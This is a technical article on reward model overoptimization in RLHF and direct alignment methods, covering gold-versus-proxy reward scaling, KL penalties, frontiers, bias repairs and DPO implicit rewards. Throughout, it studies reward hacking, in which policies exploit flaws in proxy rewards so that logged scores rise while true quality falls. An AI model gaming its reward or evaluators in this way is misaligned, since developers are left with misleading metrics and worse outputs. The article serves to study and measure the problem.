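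Both gold reward curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d=a/2b$, and the gold reward returns to its starting level at $d=a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. With illustrative values of $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the gain peaks at one standard deviation of gold reward, at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 samples. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The proxy reward keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who sees only the proxy curve can't tell where the gold reward peaked.

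Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain in gold reward.

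Random error explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$ with mean zero, both normally distributed. Among responses with a proxy score of $s$, the expected gold reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(s-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise has a third of the gold reward's variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.75 points of gold reward. Such noise makes progress look faster than it is, but it never makes the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately and that the curves may not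 hold for models that can.

One remedy is to collect new comparisons during training and replace the reward model. If the same fitted constants hold after every replacement, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts that splitting the run into $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold reward. But scores from different rounds come from different reward models, so a developer has to rescore all the checkpoints with one model to compare them.

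The relation can be erratic on a single prompt. One example from the same experiments used a 12-million-parameter proxy and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| $n$ | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
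| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also scores the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge. A gold reward of this kind is an estimate from a stronger model that also makes errors.

### How far the comparisons can carry a policy

The position of the peak should depend on how many comparisons the reward model learned from, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent gold reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a random share $p$ of the responses relevant. A policy uses $M$ comparisons to choose a relevant response, and its average KL divergence from a reference policy that ignores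 reward is at most $K$. Its expected gain in gold reward over that reference is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

This bound combines two separate limits, one from $K$ and one from $M$. For the first, a standard inequality shows that a policy within $K$ nats of the reference can gain at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for any $t>0$. The best choice of $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which matches the square root that Gao and colleagues found empirically. For the second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The largest of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average.

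Aouad and colleagues also show that well-chosen comparisons can reach this limit up to a constant factor, even with noisy labels. They conclude that the KL budget should grow like the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data supports about 2.3 more nats. With $p=1$ and $\sigma=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only raises the ceiling on the gain from 3.8 to 5.2.

The theorem predicts that gold reward will plateau rather than fall. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, so the expected proxy and gold rewards are equal under every policy. Gold reward falls when the reward model is a worse estimate. The independence assumption is also strong, because real reward models generalize from one response to similar ones.

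The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues tried best-of-$N$ with up to 8,192 samples and recorded the highest average gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. The tests could not separate the first two for this proxy, but they favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. Slow growth is therefore well supported, but its exact form is less certain. Aouad and colleagues did not use human raters or policies trained by reinforcement learning, and they needed the gold model to find each peak.

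### More accurate judges can train worse policies

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether the more accurate model also trains the better policy, using a creative writing task and only models from the Qwen3 family. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses and writes which is better instead of giving a score.

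The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which got more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Its verdicts on about 21,800 other pairs were the training labels for smaller judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. At each size, one judge learned by imitation to answer immediately, and another learned to reason first through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same prompt.

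Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In each update the current policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge picked one, and the policy trained on that pair with the DPO loss. They saved stories every 10 steps, usually for about 460 steps, and computed an Elo rating, a score fitted to wins and losses, for each of these checkpoints.

At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges on the gold evaluator's labels. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak gold rating.

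| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only peak minus reasoning peak, in gold Elo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) |

The intervals come only from resampling recorded comparisons, so repeated training runs could vary more. Policies trained with reasoning judges also dropped further from their peak by the end of training, losing 130 points on average, compared with 60 for the other policies. In a separate test, training with a reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a stronger policy than training with a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate.

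The clearest case of a misleading curve involved a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The later checkpoint should beat the earlier one about 72% of the time according to the judge's ratings, but about 15% of the time according to the gold ratings. The policy finished with a lower gold rating than one whose judge had no special training (501 to 542), but ten steps earlier it had led by 577 to 414, so a difference at a single checkpoint can easily be noise.

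Raychev and colleagues fitted each evaluator's ratings separately, so the ratings of 1,971 and 501 are not on a common scale, and only changes within one set of ratings are meaningful. Ratings also depend on which checkpoints are included. For example, the 4-billion-parameter policy with an answer-only judge of the same size peaks at 961 in one set of gold ratings and at 1,488 in another.

Larger answer-only judges continued to raise the peak gold rating even when they were bigger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak was 1,488 with a judge of the same size and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Reasoning judges improved less regularly with size, and the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. The largest policy peaked earliest, around step 130, compared with about step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy.

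Raychev and colleagues also varied the KL coefficient from 0.1 down to 0.002, using an answer-only judge. The peak gold rating rose from 357 at the largest value to 1,122 at the smallest, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. The KL divergence at those two peaks was 0.061 and 0.887 nats after smoothing. In this range, policies that moved further from the reference also had higher gold ratings, so growing distance alone is not a sign of overoptimization.

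A more accurate judge can train a worse policy because accuracy on a fixed set gives every pair equal weight and leaves out the stories that the policy will write later. Two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions if they err on different pairs. The experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the worse result, since the two kinds of judge also had different training methods. Accuracy was informative but far from decisive in earlier work by Wen and colleagues, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites. They optimized a policy against each of ten reward models, and the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the policy's results was 0.75 with best-of-$n$ and 0.61 with PPO.

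The gold evaluator is a learned model and has the same answer-only format as the judges that did better. Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger Qwen3 model compare stories from the best checkpoints in two settings. It preferred the answer-only policies' stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to confirm the ranking. In the setting where the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the answer-only policy's best-rated stories began with the same line. Human readers might not rate such a repetitive collection so highly.

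### Repairs that move the bias

Developers who find that a reward model favours an irrelevant feature, such as length, often try to subtract that feature's effect. They then check the repaired model on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit set alone can show whether the repair removed the bias or moved it to another feature, even if the audit includes the true reward of every response.

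The proof describes each response by three numbers, which could stand for length, confidence and quality. These numbers are independent in the audit set but may be correlated in the reference policy's responses. The reward model adds all three, the repaired version leaves out length, and the true reward is quality alone. Optimizing a reward with KL coefficient $\beta$ shifts the average of each number by its covariance with that reward under the reference policy, divided by $\beta$. Leaving out length therefore changes average confidence by $-\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{confidence})/\beta$ and average quality by $-\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{quality})/\beta$, with different results for each of four reference policies.

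| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | $+0.5/\beta$ | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | $-0.5/\beta$ | $+0.5/\beta$ | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | Slightly above 0 | $-0.5/\beta$ | Slightly below 0 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | $-0.5/\beta$ | Overcorrection |

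Every row uses the same reward model, repair and audit set, so the audit scores don't differ between rows. Audit scores that depend only on the order of responses also can't detect when a repair shrinks the reward's scale, and shrinking the scale acts like raising the KL coefficient.

The proof relies on an audit set that differs from the reference policy's own responses. If the audit set is a sample of those responses and $\beta$ is known, one can estimate the trained policy's averages by weighting high-reward responses more heavily. That estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy often produces responses that the reference policy almost never produces.

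Measuring the trained policies' own outputs does separate the four cases. A developer trains one policy on the original reward and another on the repaired one, then compares the averages of quality and other features across their outputs. Lamparth and colleagues' proof is short because they define the four cases by these averages. This is difficult in practice because the developer needs an independent measure of quality and a list of features to watch, and the bias can still move to a feature that isn't on the list. None of the 30 published repair methods that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough evidence to certify success.

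They also tested a published length correction on five reward models. On a set of general instructions, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all prompts. But best-of-$n$ compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. With one of the reward models, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

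In their main experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens of response. They ran four seeds for each value of $\lambda$.

| | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
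| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence on trivia | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and the multiple-choice test showed no harm. On trivia questions, the model became less accurate and slightly more confident, and its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. The size of the accuracy drop is uncertain (the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at $\lambda=8$ is 29% to 52%), and most changes at $\lambda=4$ were too small to be conclusive. Lamparth and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words and tends to score poorly with reward models, but they did not test this directly.

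The logged rewards could not have shown which policy was better, because the same text gets a different reward in each run. A 170-token response loses 6.8 points at $\lambda=4$ and 13.6 at $\lambda=8$. Lamparth and colleagues therefore use the reward curves only to check that each run was learning, and do not compare them across penalty strengths.

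## How can runs with different KL penalties be compared?

Lowering the KL coefficient lets a policy move further from the reference and collect more reward, so two runs that differ only in this coefficient should end with different scores. If both policies are trained to their optimum, we can calculate the difference exactly.

### The policy that a penalty selects

For a single prompt, the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty is

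$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As Zhao notes, a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for $r$ and substitute it into the objective. For any policy $\pi$,

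$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\beta$.

In the three-response example, where the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policies are:

| KL coefficient | Probability of a, b, c | Mean reward | KL divergence (nats) | Mean reward after penalty |
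|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.325, 0.322, 0.353 | 1.028 | 0.084 | 0.861 |
| 1 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.037, 0.163, 0.801 | 1.764 | 0.915 | 1.306 |
| 0.25 | 0.001, 0.027, 0.972 | 1.972 | 1.468 | 1.605 |

Both reward columns rise as the coefficient falls, as they would with any reward model. The derivative of the mean reward with respect to $1/\beta$ equals the variance of the reward under the policy, which can't be negative. A fully trained run with a smaller coefficient therefore never has a lower mean reward, so its higher score is no evidence that its responses are better. Subtracting the penalty doesn't help, because a smaller coefficient also reduces the penalty for each nat of divergence.

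Suppose a second team uses the same reference policy and a KL coefficient of 1, but its reward model gives scores of 0, 2 and 4. The reward and the coefficient enter the formula only through $r/\beta$, so multiplying every reward by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. Equal coefficients therefore mean equal regularization only when the rewards have the same scale. The second team gets the policy in the 0.5 row and logs a mean reward of 2 × 1.764 = 3.528, while the first team, also with a coefficient of 1, logs 1.350. Part of this gap is a real difference between the policies, since the first team's reward model would give the second policy a mean of 1.764, and the rest comes from the change of units.

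### The coefficient in effect

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation also changes the strength of the KL penalty. If $s$ is the standard deviation, training on $r/s$ with coefficient $\beta$ is the same as training on $r$ with coefficient $\beta s$. Lamparth and colleagues point out that $s$ changes as the policy does, so the effective coefficient drifts during a run.

The effective coefficient can drift down or up during training. In the three-response example, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.78 under the reference policy and 0.50 under the policy in the 0.5 row. If a developer divides each batch of rewards by its own standard deviation, a nominal coefficient of 1 is effectively 0.78 at the start and 0.50 when the policy reaches that row. A running standard deviation can instead raise the effective coefficient, because it includes old, lower rewards. In the earlier example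 of a steadily rising reward, the running standard deviation grew from 1.04 at step 100 to 3.38 at step 2,000, which would more than triple the effective coefficient.

Rescaling over a mixed batch also makes the arbitrary shift between prompts affect training. The two reward models in the recipe and medical example predict identical preferences, and without rescaling they would train identical policies. But the standard deviation of all four scores is 1.1 for model 1 and 7.6 for model 2, so model 2's run would have an effective KL coefficient almost seven times as large. None of this happens if the code subtracts the KL penalty first and rescales the difference, because the reward and the penalty are then rescaled by the same factor.

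Removing a bias from a reward also changes the reward's scale. Suppose a reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each with mean zero and variance 1. If the three features are uncorrelated, removing length lowers the reward's variance from 3 to 2, which acts like raising the KL coefficient by 22%. If length and confidence have a correlation of −0.8, removing length raises the variance from 1.4 to 2, which acts like lowering the coefficient by 16%. A feature can become more or less common after the edit only because the relative strength of the KL penalty changed. To separate this from the effect of removing the bias, Lamparth and colleagues suggest rescaling the edited reward to its original scale or trying several coefficients.

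### Reward–KL frontiers

Since the nominal coefficient is unreliable, researchers often plot mean reward against measured KL divergence for each run or checkpoint. The best reward achievable at each divergence forms a curve called the frontier. In the three-response example, the frontier starts at a reward of 0.7 and a divergence of 0, passes through the rows of the table, and ends at a reward of 2 and a divergence of 1.609 nats, where the policy always gives response c. The slope at each point equals the KL coefficient there. Near the row with a coefficient of 0.5, for instance, an extra 0.01 nats of divergence raises the reward by about 0.005.

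The comparison requires that one frozen reward model score all the policies on the same prompts and that every divergence be measured from the same reference policy. Rescaling the training reward then only moves a run along the frontier. The two teams above would both be on the frontier, at different points, so neither has the better training method. A run below the frontier gets less reward than one on it at the same divergence.

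Tracing the curve usually takes many training runs, but there is a shortcut. The formula for the optimal policy implies that

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=2$, this turns the table's row for a coefficient of 1 into the row for 0.5. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a token-by-token version from earlier work, which mixes the outputs of the trained and reference models before each token is sampled. A developer could use this version to bring two runs to roughly the same divergence before comparing them. It is only approximate, and it assumes that training reached the optimum.

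Lee and colleagues needed a frontier of win rate against divergence from the original model because their method, ε-DPO, changes the KL coefficient for each preference pair during training, which leaves no single coefficient to compare. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on dialogue, with starting coefficients from 0.5 to 0.01. A separate preference model then compared the models' responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. ε-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO. TR-DPO, a third method that updates the reference policy during training, moved further from the original model than the other two and had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same divergence. Each curve was drawn from only four coefficients, so small gaps between the curves are weak evidence of a difference between methods.

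Two methods can also share a frontier and still produce different text. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) introduces KLQ, which learns a value for each possible next token and derives the policy from those values, and compares it with PPO. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarize posts and answer in dialogues, using a range of KL coefficients. The two methods' frontiers nearly coincided. Neither rose smoothly, as an exact frontier would, which suggests how noisy single runs are. However, a GPT-4o mini judge preferred KLQ's responses at every coefficient on both tasks. The intervals were wide, with only 32 prompts per task, but a plot of reward against divergence would not show this kind of difference.

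### Overoptimization in direct alignment

DPO is one of the direct alignment methods, whose frontiers usually show win rate instead of mean reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) examined three of these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Here, $m$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses.

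| Method | Loss | Margin with the lowest loss when labels agree |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | None; a larger margin always helps |
| IPO (identity preference optimization) | $(m-1)^2$ | Exactly 1 |
| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | Any margin of at least 1 |

With $\beta=0.1$, the IPO loss is lowest when the gap between the log-ratios is 10, while the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The same coefficient therefore constrains the two methods differently.

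Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven KL coefficients for each method. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. The 6.9-billion-parameter policies with the loosest constraints performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. At the same coefficient, IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model than DPO and SLiC, and its largest model showed little or no overoptimization. The 1-billion-parameter models drifted much further than the larger ones and began to deteriorate almost immediately.

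The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to gold reward under reinforcement learning also described these win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence did about as well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as divergence grows, but they don't determine the formula. Correcting for length changed the frontier, but the win rate still rose and then fell. At low divergences, the length-corrected policy had a lower win rate than the standard one.

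These are old, small models, but later work offers an explanation that doesn't depend on their size. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, expand the loss around the start of training. With $\rho=m/\beta$ for the gap in log-ratios, the DPO loss on one pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)\approx\log 2-\frac{\beta\rho}{2}+\frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}.$$

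The middle term raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the squared term limits that change. If the current policy had generated both responses, the average gradient of the squared term would point in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence. In ordinary DPO the responses come from a fixed dataset, so the two directions match well only while the policy is close to the model that generated those responses. When the policy is further away, the squared term can raise the probability of responses that nobody has compared.

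Nguyen and colleagues checked this in an example with four possible responses. The two gradients agreed closely when the coefficient was large, but diverged as it shrank and could point in opposing directions. The coefficient in DPO is therefore least informative about the runs that move furthest from the reference policy. They propose giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce than the reference policy, with a cap on the weights to limit noise. This reduced overoptimization most when the coefficient was small.

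A similar hump in reinforcement learning may have a different cause. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes DPO's problem as overfitting to the preference data, and distinguishes this from the problem of a policy that explores new responses and finds some that the reward model overrates. A DPO run and a PPO run at the same divergence may therefore need different checks.

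### Equal KL divergence, different policies

Plots of this kind compare runs by KL divergence, but some of that divergence may not raise the reward. Suppose response c has two equally good phrasings, each with a reference probability of 0.1. The optimal policy for a coefficient of 1 uses both equally often. A policy that gives response c just as often, but always in the first phrasing, has the same mean reward of 1.350, but its divergence is 0.690 nats instead of 0.323. Real policies often come to favor particular wordings, and each such preference adds to the divergence whether or not it affects quality.

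A policy with a small divergence can also carry a large risk. Suppose the reference policy gives some strange response once in a million samples and the trained policy gives it 10% of the time, while all other responses keep their relative probabilities. The divergence is only about 1.06 nats, close to the 0.915 nats of the policy in the 0.5 row, which only shifts probability among three common responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the KL penalty is too weak for this reason. The paper measures how well the data cover a policy by averaging $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's responses, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. The average ratio is 3.3 for the policy in the 0.5 row and about 10,000 for the one with the strange response.

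Huang and colleagues replace the logarithm in DPO's loss with a function that also penalizes the ratio itself. Assuming Bradley-Terry preferences, they prove that the resulting method can compete with any policy that the preference data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. Reporting the average ratio or the largest log-ratios next to the KL divergence would make sense when comparing runs, although rare extreme responses make the average ratio hard to estimate.

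Some studies compute the divergence in the other direction, from the reference policy to the trained one, which can change the value. In the three-response example, the two directions give similar results at a coefficient of 1 (0.323 nats, or 0.327 when reversed), but at 0.5 the divergence is 0.915 nats, or 1.213 when reversed. Lee and colleagues plot the reversed divergence in one of their experiments, so those values shouldn't be plotted on the same axis as the ones from the main plots of Rafailov and colleagues.

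Most code estimates the KL divergence from samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual estimate, the difference between the two models' log-probabilities at each token the policy produced. Brown and colleagues note that the divergences at each step add up, on average, to the divergence of the whole response. Converting a logged per-token mean to a whole-response divergence therefore requires the response length. A mean of 0.1 nats per token is 10 nats for a 100-token response and 40 nats for a 400-token one.

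The estimates are also noisy. For a coefficient of 1, the log-ratio is −1.03 for response a, −0.03 for b and 0.97 for c. Under the policy, these values average 0.323 with a standard deviation of 0.77, so an estimate from 64 samples has a standard error of about 0.1. Adding $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi-1$ to each log-ratio leaves the average unchanged, because the added term averages zero, and cuts the standard deviation to 0.26. Two logs that use different estimators can therefore show different divergences for the same checkpoint.

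For best-of-$n$, researchers often calculate the divergence with the formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$ instead of estimating it from samples. The formula gives 0.193 nats for $n=2$, but it is exact only if the draws never tie. With three possible responses, ties are common, and the true divergence is 0.141 nats. Best-of-2 has a mean reward of 1.11, compared with 1.13 on the frontier at the true divergence and 1.20 at the formula's divergence, so most of its apparent inefficiency would come from the formula's error. Ties matter much less for long responses, and they don't explain why Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold reward. Equal divergence therefore doesn't mean that a best-of-$n$ policy and one trained by reinforcement learning are equally optimized.

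### Resetting the reference policy

The equivalence between reward scale and KL coefficient describes where training should end up, and real runs may arrive somewhere else. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with reference resets, which replace the reference policy with the current one at regular intervals. If each round reaches its optimum, every round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ once more, and after $k$ rounds

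$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy after $k$ rounds with coefficient $\beta$ is the same as the optimal policy for a single round with coefficient $\beta/k$. Five rounds with $\beta = 0.3$ should therefore give the same policy as one round with $\beta = 0.06$.

Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, resetting every 200 steps, and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They compared this run with the run without resets at step 1,200. By the formula, the two should match at step 1,000, after five rounds, but a sixth round only lowers the equivalent coefficient from 0.06 to 0.05. The proxy rewards were similar, as predicted, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets.

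No fixed coefficient closed the gap. On a plot of gold reward against divergence from the initial model, the runs with resets did better than those with any of the fixed coefficients tried. Ackermann and colleagues also kept the original reference and lowered the coefficient to $\beta/2$, $\beta/3$ and so on in successive rounds, which has the same sequence of optimal policies as resetting. This improved on a fixed coefficient but still fell short of resets. The gold model's win rates against the dataset's summaries show how the benefit varied:

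| Policy | DPO | DPO with resets (TR-DPO) | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four GRPO policies a great deal and the fourth not at all, and they made little difference to DPO.

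Ackermann and colleagues propose an explanation based on how sharply the reward changes around a policy. When a tiny change in a response causes a big jump in its score, the reward model is probably wrong about at least one version. After each reset, the gradient of the reward spiked and then shrank, and as it shrank, the proxy reward model's predictions for the policy's current responses became more accurate. Resets give training repeated chances to settle in flat regions, where the reward changes little, but this takes many more steps. The supporting proof treats responses as points in a continuous space, although text is discrete, and the reward model can still be wrong in a flat region.

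They then penalized large gradients directly and dropped the KL penalty. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a win rate of 59.2% this way, compared with 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with no regularization. GPT-4.1 Nano both judged these results and labelled the training preferences, so the comparison favours responses that GPT-4.1 Nano rates highly. School mathematics problems avoid this bias because they have known answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model got 37.5% of the test problems right before training. After training on a language model judge's scores, it got 67.8% right with the gradient penalty, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 1.9% with neither. The best and worst of these three runs both had a KL coefficient of zero.

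## Can implicit rewards be compared between DPO runs?

The formula for the implicit reward in DPO leaves out part of the reward it stands for, and how much it leaves out depends on the KL coefficient and the reference policy. Two runs can therefore leave out different amounts, even though both logs use the same formula and neither run has a separate reward model.

### The missing term

The optimal policy for a reward $r$ multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$. Dividing both sides by the reference probability, taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

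$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x).$$

The implicit reward is the reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, a term that is the same for every response to a prompt but differs between prompts. *Reward Auditor* (2025) notes that evaluators can ignore this term when they compare responses to the same prompt. It generally doesn't cancel in other comparisons.

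In the three-response example, where a, b and c have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policies have these implicit rewards:

| KL coefficient | Missing term | Implicit reward of a, b, c | Margin of c over a | Gap in log-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.861 | −0.861, 0.139, 1.139 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.027 | −1.027, −0.027, 0.973 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.306 | −1.306, −0.306, 0.694 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1.605 | −1.605, −0.605, 0.395 | 2 | 8 |

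All four policies are optimal for the same reward. As the coefficient $\beta$ falls, the probability of response c rises from 35% to 97%, but its implicit reward falls from 1.139 to 0.395. A probability can't exceed 1, so the log-ratio of a response that started at 0.2 can't exceed 1.61. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times this log-ratio, so its maximum falls with $\beta$.

The margins agree because the missing term cancels. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes $\beta$ as the factor that converts log-ratios into units of reward. Without this conversion, the margin doubles each time $\beta$ halves, so anyone who recomputes margins from saved log-probabilities has to multiply by that run's $\beta$.

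Changing the reference policy also changes the implicit reward. Suppose another run starts from a policy that already gives c 90% of the time and a and b 5% each. With the same reward and a coefficient of 1, the trained policy gives c 97% of the time, compared with 53% in the original example. But c's implicit reward is only 0.078, compared with 0.973, because its probability had little room to rise. Within a single run, excellent answers likewise get implicit rewards near zero on prompts that the reference policy already handled well.

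Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt also adds 10 to the missing term, so the implicit rewards stay the same. DPO thus removes the arbitrary shift that makes reward models hard to compare. Rafailov and colleagues show that the implicit reward is the one version of the reward for which $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ averages 1 over the reference policy's responses. Its zero point therefore depends on the run's coefficient and reference policy. Subtracting the average implicit reward of a fixed set of responses to the same prompt removes that dependence. In every row of the table, c is 1.3 points above the average response of the original reference policy.

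### An average that measures movement

The average implicit reward of a policy's own responses is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\hat r(x,y)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This follows from the definition of KL divergence and holds for any policy, good or bad. The average implicit rewards for the policies in the table are 0.167, 0.323, 0.458 and 0.367. The last policy has the highest mean reward but the second-highest average implicit reward.

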